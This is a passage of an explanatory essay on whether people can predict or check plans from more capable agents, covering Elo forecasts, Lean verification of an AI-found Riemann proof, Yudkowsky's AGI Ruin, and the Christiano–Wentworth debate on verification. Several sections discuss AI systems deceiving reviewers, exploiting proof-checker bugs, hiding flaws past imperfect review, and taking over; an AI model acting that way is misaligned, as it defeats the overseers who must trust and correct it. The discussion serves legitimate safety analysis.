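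The higher figure also depends heavily on the planner's reliability. Suppose the planner always recognises suitable ground but mistakes unsuitable ground for suitable one time in ten. It then recommends plan B with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the ground is suitable in about 53% of those cases (0.1 / 0.19). The council's forecast after seeing plan B is then about 0.59, slightly lower than its forecast for plan A. If the planner makes this mistake only one time in a hundred, the forecast is about 0.89. Occasional errors matter this much because unsuitable ground is nine times as likely as suitable ground, so even a small error rate produces many false recommendations. A reviewer should therefore require a more reliable planner before trusting a plan that looks less likely to work.

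### How the forecast firms up with skill

Chess players measure ability with Elo ratings, and these turn a difference in skill into a forecast. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or 0.99.

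| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A draw counts as half a win, so a player with an expected score of 0.91 may have less than a 91% chance of winning. The player could earn that score with 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or with 82 wins and 18 draws. As the player's rating lead grows, the result becomes steadily easier to forecast, but a beginner remains just as unsure of the next move.

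Ratings are useful to a weak observer because they are calculated only from the results of past games, which doesn't require understanding any of the moves. Knowing a player's rating is like knowing that a friend has driven to the airport many times.

The formula becomes less trustworthy when the rating gap is very large. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used ratings to estimate an amateur's chances at 1 in 500 against a master rated 2200 and 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853. titotal warned that such estimates are crude, and that the real odds against Carlsen would depend more on whether he was drunk. Once one player is that much stronger, nearly all the remaining doubt comes from things that ratings leave out, so a forecast shouldn't approach certainty as quickly as the formula does.

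The formula also uses the gap between the two players, not the gap between them and the observer. A novice watching Kasparov play Deep Blue in 1997 was far weaker than both and could not predict their moves, but could not be confident about the winner either, because the two were close in strength. An observer can forecast the result only if the agent is strong compared with whatever stands in its way. A flood engineer may be far more capable than the council and still have little chance of containing a severe enough flood. The council would be wrong to infer that the scheme will succeed just because it can't follow the engineer's reasoning.

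### What a goal leaves out

A chess spectator who knows that White is much stronger can predict that White will win, but not which pieces will survive. White might win with the queen still on the board or after giving it up, and in 20 moves or in 90. The goal groups the possible endings into wins, draws and losses. The forecast puts a high probability on the wins taken together, but doesn't show how to divide that probability among them.

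The same limit applies to every forecast based on an agent's goal. The passenger can expect to reach the airport, but can't tell from the driver's goal whether the trip will involve tolls, a speeding fine or a scrape to the car. In the flood example, the 0.95 probability that the town centre stays dry is the same whether plan B diverts the water into an empty meadow or through somebody's farm.

Greater skill doesn't remove this limit. Increasing White's lead from 400 points to 800 raises the expected score from 0.91 to 0.99, but we still can't predict what will happen to White's rooks. A player who cares only about winning will give up a rook for even a slightly better chance of victory. Likewise, if the farm doesn't matter to the planner, the farmer could lose everything for a slight improvement in the flood defences, and the council's forecast would still come true.

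Observers can sometimes use what they know about the domain to predict some of what an agent will do. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) gives the example that any successful chess program will protect its queen, because doing so reliably helps it win. Arbital also considers an agent whose goal is unknown. If people found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables were an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Arbital calls the underlying idea instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to find the same means useful.

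These forecasts are only rules of thumb, based on knowing what is useful in chess or engineering. A strong program will give up its queen, for example, when that wins the game. The forecasts also cover only things that help or hinder the agent, and the farm may do neither. A council that cares about the farm has to ask whether the centre will stay dry and the farm will survive, and it needs evidence that the planner's goals include both.

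### The chess case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They begin by separating hard predictions from easy ones. As Changing Lanes' *Book Review* summarizes it, you would lose to Mike Tyson, Roger Federer or Magnus Carlsen in their prime at whatever each did best, but nobody could predict the sequence of events leading to your loss.

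Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes other examples from the book's introduction. Nobody can say which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you will almost certainly not win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt. These examples resemble the pinball more than the chess game. The ice melts because almost every path the molecules could take leads to the same end, so random motion is enough. Carlsen would not win with random moves, and he wins because he picks out the paths that lead to a win. You therefore need to know what he wants and how good he is at getting it to forecast his win, whereas you need to know some physics to forecast that the ice will melt.

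The online supplements develop the chess case with Stockfish 17, and Yudkowsky and Soares extend it to AI systems that act in the real world. They argue that as such systems get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do, but easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

Knowing how good an agent is at achieving its goals does not reveal what those goals are. In the website's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, as Stockfish does when it "funnels reality" towards checkmate. As minds get better at prediction, they tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict. Getting better at steering does not make them agree on where to steer. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite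 results.

In a passage Kraus quotes, the book explains that it describes Stockfish as "wanting" to win when the engine defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, without attributing feelings to the engine. This sense of "wanting" is enough for forecasting, as it is with the thermostat.

So the chess case supports the claim that if an AI system has a goal and is much more capable than everyone who opposes it, it will probably reach that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue separately that such a system would have a goal harmful to people, and most of that argument concerns how companies train AI.

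The forecast in the book's title also differs from a forecast that Stockfish will win. Stockfish's goal is to checkmate its opponent, so if it succeeds, the opponent loses. As Kraus describes the book's argument, a superintelligence would pursue "strange alien purposes" and see little use in keeping people around. Human deaths would then be a side effect of pursuing a goal that nobody can specify in advance, and they can't be predicted just from the assumption that the superintelligence will achieve its goal. To predict extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument about means, like the inference from the alien machine's cables. They have to show that almost any goal would give a superintelligence reasons to act in ways that people would not survive.

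Critics have mostly questioned whether an AI system would have the decisive advantage in the real world that Stockfish has in chess. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that chess is a poor model because both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals and scientists have no such view of their problems. Even the cleverest are regularly surprised, and they often have to wait for the results of slow experiments. Chess players also start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The review notes that the scientists who helped the Allies build the atomic bomb and break German codes did not end up running the war.

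These objections cast doubt on whether an AI system would know its environment well enough and be strong enough relative to its opposition, and neither question can be settled from a chess program's record. They do not affect the reasoning about Kasparov or the airport. Yudkowsky's idea of a rich domain counts against the objections, because a setting with more ways for a plan to go wrong may also offer more ways to win. Neither the objections nor this idea provides a measure of real-world ability comparable to an Elo rating.

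*Understanding AI* also suggests that a person facing a chess program can close the gap in skill by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends, which gives them about an even chance of winning. The Elo formula gives the same answer, since two copies have the same rating and therefore an expected score of 0.5 each. People threatened by one AI system could likewise ask another for advice. In chess this works because the second copy is certain to try to win for whoever uses it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, according to Kraus, that people would not know how to steer the other AI systems well enough to keep them on humanity's side.

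## Failing to foresee a plan and failing to judge it once seen

Vinge's Principle limits what an observer can know before a more capable agent has chosen a plan. A reviewer sees the plan after it has been chosen and only has to judge whether it is good, which can be much easier than coming up with it.

Suppose someone asks you to write 55,409,243 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. If you tried each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, you would succeed at the 900th attempt. If a friend tells you that the answer is 6,997 × 7,919, you can check it in a minute with a single multiplication, even though you could not have predicted which numbers the friend would name. The check works whether the friend is clever, honest or guessing.

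So people can fail to foresee an answer and still judge it once they see it. A chess novice usually can't foresee the best move or judge it, and an extension of the copying argument explains why. A novice who could always recognise the best move could check every legal move, pick the best one and play as well as Deep Blue. Novices can't play that well, so they can't reliably recognise the best move either.

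Being able to judge plans lets someone find a good one only if they can list the options and test them one by one. A number with hundreds of digits has far too many possible factors to test this way, so being able to check a factorisation isn't enough to find one. Most real plans also have too many alternatives to list. A town council could never list every possible flood scheme, so it might judge schemes well without being able to design one.

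### What a proof checker establishes

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Few people had foreseen the result, and nobody could have predicted those steps. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that one week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

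Yet it took only a day to judge the proof. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could do this by hand, but the number of steps makes a computer necessary. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, must accept every proof. It tests only whether each step obeys the rules, so it doesn't matter who thought of the step or why it is there.

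The communities had to establish four things:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

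Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel accepted the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind them.

None of this required anyone to understand the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as almost unreadable. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI models. The 22 November version deduces the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reviewer can therefore be sure that an argument is correct but have little idea why it works.

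The mathematicians had to trust the checkers but not Claude's goals, honesty or ability, so this is output evaluation in a nearly pure form. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that powerful AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen a system try this without being told to, but created a checker to guard against it. The checker has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The communities used it on the Riemann hypothesis.

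A Lean file is a computer program as well as a proof, so running it can have side effects. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, describes its author's attempt to check an earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long and generated by Anthropic. He ran it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the machine. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities ran their validity checks on an inert copy, which any malicious code in the original could not affect.

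The checkers also don't test whether a statement is the one people care about. Xena gives Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false and no checker would accept a proof of it. But a similar mistake can turn a hard statement into an easy one, and the checkers would then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

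In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a computer had checked the code could easily have assumed so.

### Why a plan has no such checker

Suppose a council asked for a formal proof that a flood scheme will keep the town centre dry. The proof would rest on assumptions about the rainfall, the ground and the river. A checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but someone would still have to dig to test the ones about the ground.

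Writing the statement would also be difficult, because a scheme that keeps the town centre dry may still ruin a farm. The council could add the farm, the drinking water and the fish to the statement, but it would never know that the list was complete. Even mathematical statements can be long. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because the library doesn't yet contain all the necessary definitions. Unlike the Hodge conjecture, a good outcome for everyone in a town has no agreed definition.

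John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), makes the same point with the example of buying a fridge. If an AI system gave you a formal proof that a particular fridge was the best for you by your long-term values, you could check the logic. But the proof would rest on assumptions about your values, and Wentworth doubts that he understands his own well enough to tell whether such assumptions are right.

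Reviewers can still check parts of a plan well. Besides the engineer's load calculations, they can use proofs about software, such as a proof that the program controlling a set of sluice gates never opens two at once. These results hold whatever the planner wants, but they don't cover questions the reviewer didn't think to ask or errors in the model of the river.

Yudkowsky's comment on the Riemann hypothesis, quoted by Mowshowitz, relies on a similar distinction. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". This alarms him because he thinks it includes making AI better at making AI. If he is right, AI systems will improve fastest at work that people can test, and their skill at that work will be weak evidence about the quality of plans that people can't test.

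### An air conditioner in the tenth century

Yudkowsky's two kinds of uncontainability match the two failures. A cognitively uncontainable agent has options we would not think of. A strongly uncontainable agent has options we would not recognise as good even if someone showed them to us, because they depend on facts we don't know.

His example is a person in the tenth century who wants to cool a house. This person could suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. If someone showed them the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because they don't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, or that electricity can drive a compressor. Thinking faster or more cleverly would not help much, because the blueprint does not contain the facts they need.

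A reviewer who meets an unfamiliar plan could be in any of three positions.

**A reviewer may recognise a good plan on sight without having been able to foresee it.** Someone who had never thought of running river water over the walls of a house to cool it would probably see at once why it might work. The two factors of 55,409,243 are a clearer example, because they are hard to find by hand but easy to check by multiplying.

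**After an explanation, the reviewer recognises that the plan works.** The air conditioner is an example, because the blueprint makes sense to the tenth-century observer once he has learned about gases and electricity, as it does to an engineering student today.

**The reviewer never understands the plan.** Yudkowsky compares this to a chimpanzee encountering an air conditioner. He leaves open whether any useful subject is beyond human understanding in this way. He excludes the trivial kind of understanding in which a person with enough paper follows rules that simulate another mind's understanding.

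An explanation helps the reviewer only if it is true. The tenth-century observer might be able to test part of it, for example by letting compressed air out of a bladder and feeling that it comes out cool. Such an explanation replaces one baffling plan with several smaller claims, some of which the observer can test separately. For the rest, the observer depends on the explainer's honesty and knowledge.

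The observer could also ignore the blueprint and switch the machine on, though Yudkowsky's example excludes this because the observers have only a sketch and no working machine. A trial would convince anyone that the air comes out cold, even someone who never understood why. But it would not have revealed that the gases in many twentieth-century air conditioners damage the ozone layer, which the manufacturers themselves did not know for decades. A full trial of a plan with irreversible effects would also cause those effects.

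Yudkowsky gives two general arguments for expecting strong uncontainability. The first is that people only partly understand some rich domains. His main example is human psychology, because the known ways of influencing people were often surprising and there are probably more to discover. The second argument is historical. People in the tenth century could not have recognised many twentieth-century solutions, even though they were the same species as the people who found them, and Yudkowsky asks why our generation should be the first to know all the laws that matter.

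The historical argument gives good evidence that a better-informed planner will have plans we can't recognise without an explanation, but almost none that it will have plans we could never understand. People in the tenth century belonged to the same species as we do, so they could presumably have learned what an air conditioner does. Yudkowsky's only support for plans we could never understand is the comparison with the chimpanzee, and people differ from chimpanzees in ways that may matter here, such as having written language and mathematics.

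On the other side, he notes that people know some domains very well, such as the chemistry of lead and gold. He also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilisations although the universe seems to have room for many. If unknown physics allowed travel faster than light, aliens could reach us more easily, and their absence would be even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that even very advanced agents can't travel that fast. Both arguments are about physical limits, so they would reassure a reviewer more about a chemical process than about a plan to change people's minds.

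*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, questions how much AI systems will know that people don't. Christiano thinks they might understand roughly the same things as people but slightly better, or might understand less and make up for it with speed. He thinks this is very unclear and that Yudkowsky is far too confident. If Christiano is right, a reviewer will more often face plans that are long and tiring to check than plans like the blueprint.

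### Yudkowsky's case against checking

Christiano was responding to *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points in which Yudkowsky argues that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will by default kill everyone. Yudkowsky published the list in 2022 and revised it in 2025. Four of the points concern people trying to check what such a system proposes.

In item 28, Yudkowsky argues that a system smarter than us considers possibilities that we don't, so we can't check them all in our heads or see all the consequences of what it proposes. In item 29, he adds that its proposals take effect through the real world, which is huge and only partly known to us, so we can't tell by inspecting them whether their effects will be good.

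Item 30 applies this to what he calls a pivotal act, an action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. He argues that because people don't know how to perform such an act today, an AI system that planned one would have to use knowledge we lack, at least the knowledge that a certain series of actions leads to the result we want. We therefore couldn't work out all the results of those actions from our own knowledge. He concludes that people couldn't safely approve any pivotal plan just by checking it.

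Item 36 returns to the air conditioner, this time with an observer in the thirteenth century, and applies the lesson to the human mind. People understand their own brains poorly, and are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis. Yudkowsky therefore expects a superintelligence to be able to defeat us by methods we would not understand even if we saw them. He grants that it might not win at abstract noughts and crosses.

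Items 28 and 29 are hard to dispute as long as they include the word "all", but they then apply to nearly every plan. No council knows all the effects of a bridge, even one its own engineers designed, yet councils still approve good bridges and reject bad ones. The items are a serious objection to checking plans only if the effects the reviewer misses are likely to be terrible. That is more likely if the planner wants something terrible or is indifferent to what the reviewer cares about.

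In item 30, Yudkowsky also makes the more general claim that if we can fully understand all the effects of an AI system's actions before it carries them out, the system must be much weaker than humans in that domain. He points out that you couldn't be sure you fully understood the effects beforehand even if the actions were those of a person exactly as clever as you who was trying to fool you.

People can sometimes judge a smarter agent's plan once they see it, even if they could not have foreseen it. A computer is far better than any person at factoring large numbers, but anyone who knows basic arithmetic can check every answer it gives. Similarly, when a strong chess program displays a forced checkmate in three moves, a novice who knows the rules can try every possible defence on a board and see that each one fails. The novice then knows everything about the plan that matters in the game,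 though the program remains much stronger.

The comparison with an equally clever person works better in rich domains. An accountant could hide a payment from an auditor of equal ability, since the accountant can choose the hiding place and the auditor has to search all the books. If the auditor were certain to find everything, the accountant would have to be worse at hiding than the auditor is at searching. Yudkowsky's inference is reasonable in a domain like this.

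A reviewer can reject any plan they can't follow. A more capable planner then doesn't make the reviewer's approval less reliable, provided the reviewer can tell when a plan is too hard to follow and doesn't merely feel that it is clear. But the reviewer loses the benefit of the rejected plans, some of which may be the best ones. Yudkowsky answers that any plan simple enough to pass would be too weak to save the world. He offers no proof, and relies on nobody having named a counterexample.

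Christiano rejects the idea that a single pivotal act is needed. He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advances in alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. If so, people would have to check many modest plans instead of one huge one, and could learn from each result before approving the next.

In 2026 a reader reassessed the list and judged item 30 to be plainly wrong. The reader worked with AI models that were much better than the reader at finding security flaws in software. The models could read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases overnight. But as of about April 2026, the reader would still have understood almost everything the models did if they had explained it step by step. Much of their advantage came from doing ordinary things quickly without getting tired.

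Critics replied that this missed the point of the item. One gave the example of a design for microscopic machines that would destroy the world's AI chips. People might understand the design in principle but need months or years to be sure that the machines would attack only the chips, and not people or the AI system's off switch, and they might not have that long. The critic added that a system deliberately manoeuvring around its reviewers would make the problem much worse.

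The reader's evidence is now out of date, at least in mathematics, because experts could not follow the ideas in an AI system's Riemann proof when it appeared. But the proof isn't enough to defend Yudkowsky's general claim, since the experts could still check the result. The critics' objection is stronger because it depends on how long a check takes and how much it must cover. Someone can confirm a single security flaw by running an attack, whereas the design for the machines needs an assurance about everything they might do.

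### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano also disagrees with item 30 about research. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in nearly every field of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation". He gave several examples when asked. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. It is easier to confirm that general relativity explains what physicists observe than to invent the theory. Software is easier to judge than to write, if people can use the program, hear a clear explanation and see good tests. People can also tell whether a quantum computer works without being able to build one.

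Most of these checks rely on something besides the proposal itself. People run the software, experiment on the computer and compare the theory with observations. A reviewer who must approve a plan before anyone acts on it may have no such evidence. Christiano thinks checking a chip design is also easier than producing one, but acknowledges that he has less first-hand experience of this. Another participant in the debate pointed out that many technologies, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, seemed like good ideas until people had built and sold them. In some cases the problems took decades to appear.

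Wentworth thinks the general claim that checking is easier than producing comes from looking at a special class of problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he begins with NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check. But because NP includes only problems with easily checked solutions, Wentworth argues that this would show only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim".

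He also gives an opposite example, in which producing a solution is easier than checking one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no general method can determine for every program whether it stops.

Christiano replied that if he asked for a program that stops and received one he couldn't follow, he would send it back and ask for another. Another commenter's example shows why this helps. Multiplying two primes is easy, but confirming that a large number is the product of two primes is hard unless whoever produced the number also supplies the primes. Similarly, a reviewer can make a plan easier to judge by requiring reasons they can check and rejecting any plan that comes without them.

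This works well when the reviewer knows what to ask for. Wentworth believes that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, and that this takes the same expertise as doing the work. Someone who hires a programmer can see whether the program runs, but may not think to ask whether other people will be able to read the code or change it later. Wentworth also mentions his own desk and chair, which seemed fine until his neck became sore and he noticed that he had been looking at the screen from an awkward angle.

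A critic answered that Wentworth had changed the subject, because Christiano claimed only that checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. It is still easier to sit in a chair and decide whether it is comfortable than to make one. The critic reads Christiano fairly, but a reviewer needs checking to be easy enough to finish in the time available. If engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a flood scheme and a proper review takes 1,000, reviewing is ten times easier than designing, but a council that can spare only 50 hours still can't do it.

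Wentworth says he doesn't need to show that most important properties are hard to check. If people's survival depends on an AI system having a property they can't check, then easily checking all the others won't save them. This is correct, but it leaves open whether such a property exists and whether people could test for it indirectly.

Even experts who know what to look for can miss an error. In the nineteenth century Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected it at once, because it checks every step. People who review ordinary plans mostly rely on their own attention, as Kempe's readers did, and can miss flaws in the same way.

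### A producer who means to deceive

Kempe made an honest mistake, but Wentworth argues in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking becomes much harder when someone is trying to get a bad product past the reviewer. He says reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing a problem carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would be competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty.

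They also disagreed about fraud. Wentworth said fraud is easier to detect than to commit only if investigators don't have to catch all or even most of it. Christiano agreed that investigators won't catch everything, but thought a meaningful chance of catching a fraud was enough for people to delegate work to AI systems.

Whether an imperfect review is enough depends on how many flawed plans the producer must get past it. Suppose a review catches a hidden flaw 30% of the time, independently on each occasion. A producer who hides a flaw in each of ten plans has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of escaping every time. That may be tolerable if the reviewer can undo the damage and stop using the producer after the first discovery. But a producer who needs only one disastrous plan approved will succeed 70% of the time.

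Christiano also thinks that people can take advantage of the fact that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, because an attacker can hide it in one place while the defender must search the whole program. But once someone points out the hole, it is usually easy to confirm. An AI system could therefore search for flaws in another system's work, and people would only have to judge what it found.

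Christiano asked for an example of software with a hole that people find hard to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth objected that a lack of such examples is weak evidence, since people would mostly not notice them even if they were common. Christiano replied that someone who claims to have found a vulnerability, but can't explain it to anyone's satisfaction, can still demonstrate it by attacking the program. He had also looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

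The evidence for Christiano's argument is strongest where people can demonstrate a flaw without causing harm, as in software, where they can attack a test copy. Nobody can demonstrate a hidden flaw in a plan for the whole world's economy this way, though they may be able to show that a particular part of it would fail.

Another commenter raised the case of an AI system that keeps pointing out flaws, which people keep fixing, until it reports that there are none left. People can't confirm that report the way they confirmed each flaw. A hidden message in a document is easy to show once someone has found it, but there is usually nothing comparable to show when a document contains no hidden message.

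Mathematicians can sometimes overcome this difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim that something never happens in any of infinitely many cases, and a finite proof would cover them all. Programmers can also prove that a small program never performs a certain forbidden action. To prove this about a plan that acts on the world, people would first have to list the forbidden effects and describe the world accurately enough to rule them out. A deceptive planner would look for an effect missing from the list.

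## Experiments on judging choices one could not have made

Christiano and Wentworth argued mostly from examples when they disputed whether checking work is easier than producing it. Other researchers have run experiments in which people or machines try to predict a choice, judge it once they have seen it, or learn to make it themselves. Most use chess or Go, where a game's result is known within hours, and a few use proposals for scientific research.

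### How often people find the engine's move

A player who picks the move that looks best is also making their best guess at what a stronger player would do. So the share of a person's moves that match a chess engine's first choice measures how well that person predicts a more capable agent.

FIDE, the international chess federation, looks for cheats with a system that Kenneth Regan built around this kind of agreement. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) explains how it works. For each position in a player's games, Regan's model starts from the gaps between the engine's ratings of the leading moves. It converts these gaps into a probability r that a player of a given skill would choose the engine's top move. Two numbers, called sensitivity and consistency, represent the player's skill, and Regan calibrated the model on millions of games. The system then compares the player's actual matches with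 the expected number:

z = (matches − sum of r) / √(sum of r × (1 − r))

Suppose r is 0.55 in each of 200 positions. The expected number of matches is 110, with a standard deviation of about 7. A player who makes 139 matches has a z-score of about 4.1, and the system flags anyone above roughly 4.

The correction for difficulty is essential because even a weak player will match the engine when only one move makes sense. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) notes that merely counting how often a player's moves match the engine's has known pitfalls. It also cites evidence that a cheat who consults an engine at just a few well-chosen moments can change results disproportionately.

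A player can also match 95% of the engine's moves and still lose nearly every game. This would happen to someone who, in each game, found the engine's move on 38 turns out of 40 but gave away the queen on one of the other two, because any competent opponent would then win.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that one strong version of Leela, an open-source chess program, chose the same move as human players 40% of the time, whether those players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. By the Elo calculation, a player rated 1900 should score about 0.99 points per game against one rated 1100, so players who agree with the program equally often can differ greatly in skill. A reviewer who agrees with most of the steps in a plan should therefore be slow to conclude that they understand it nearly as well as the planner.

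The 2020 study was mainly about predicting human moves. Leela matched them at most 46% of the time, and no version of Stockfish did as well. Although the engines were much better at chess, they were not good at predicting weaker players, who make mistakes an engine would not. The researchers got better predictions from Maia, a program they trained on human games to choose the move a person would make instead of the best one.

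Maia came in separate versions for different player ratings, and each version became much less accurate outside its own range. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with a single model that predicted both good and bad moves more accurately. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement over Maia.

The copying argument doesn't apply to predictions about a weaker player. A capable planner with enough examples might therefore learn which mistakes a weaker reviewer tends to make, even though the reviewer can't predict what the planner will propose.

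### Move 37 and the errors of game four

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth, and all five ended in resignation, according to Wikipedia's article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as an exceptionally strong and novel idea that people still discuss as an example of superhuman knowledge.

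Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) while the match was still going on. Professionals who analysed the first two games had thought AlphaGo was making mistakes and Lee was doing well until late on. Yudkowsky suspected that they had misread the board. AlphaGo chose moves only to maximise its chance of winning, and a win by half a point was as good as a win by twenty, so it had no reason to build the visible lead in territory that people expect from a strong player.

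He concluded that the observer has probably misjudged the moves, the same lesson Arbital draws from a surprising move by Deep Blue. He compared believing that you have spotted an error to believing that you can see an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye.

Yudkowsky also called the match a small-scale example of strong uncontainability, because the professionals could not see that some of AlphaGo's moves were powerful even after it had played them. The example fits the term imperfectly because the professionals, unlike the tenth-century observer of an air conditioner, had all the relevant facts. They knew the rules and could see every stone, but they did not know what followed from those facts.

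AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and this time some of its strange moves were errors. *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, a spectator's account of the match, compares them to the horizon effect in older chess programs, which blundered when the bad consequences of a move lay just beyond their search depth. AlphaGo used a different search method, but its weak moves looked similar.

Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had surprised him and invalidated at least part of what he had written. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few were simply stupid. He suggested that machines might stay partly superhuman, with flaws that people can exploit, for longer than he had assumed. He kept his original advice for chess programs, which he thought had passed that stage years earlier.

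Someone who followed the original advice would have been right about move 37 and wrong about the errors in game four. In both cases, the same program, with the same goal, made moves that looked bad to experts. The experts could learn from the program's record how often such moves were good, but not whether a particular move was.

How much this matters depends on what an error costs. Suppose one odd-looking choice in ten is a real error, and that accepting a good one gains 1 unit while accepting a bad one loses L units. Accepting all of them pays on average if

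0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L > 0

which means that L must be below 9. A Go spectator who trusts a bad move loses nothing except some pride. A town council that accepts a bad flood scheme may lose far more than nine times what a good one would gain, so it needs more evidence than the planner's record before it approves a plan that looks wrong.

The program's own estimate of its chances could provide such evidence. A LessWrong discussion, also called *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, relays a report that AlphaGo's internal statistics predicted victory with high confidence about three hours into a game. Lee resigned half an hour later. Those figures gave anyone who saw them information about the result that the professionals could not get from the board. But a program that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge its chances as well, and a deceptive planner could give a reviewer a false figure.

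While the first game still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky also wrote that a match score of three games to two, for either side, would surprise him most. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, so it would have been a coincidence for AlphaGo to be almost exactly as strong as Lee by then. The final score of four to one fitted this forecast, which required no understanding of any move. But this was only one match, and the forecast left open which player would win.

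### Strong programs that lose to weak opponents

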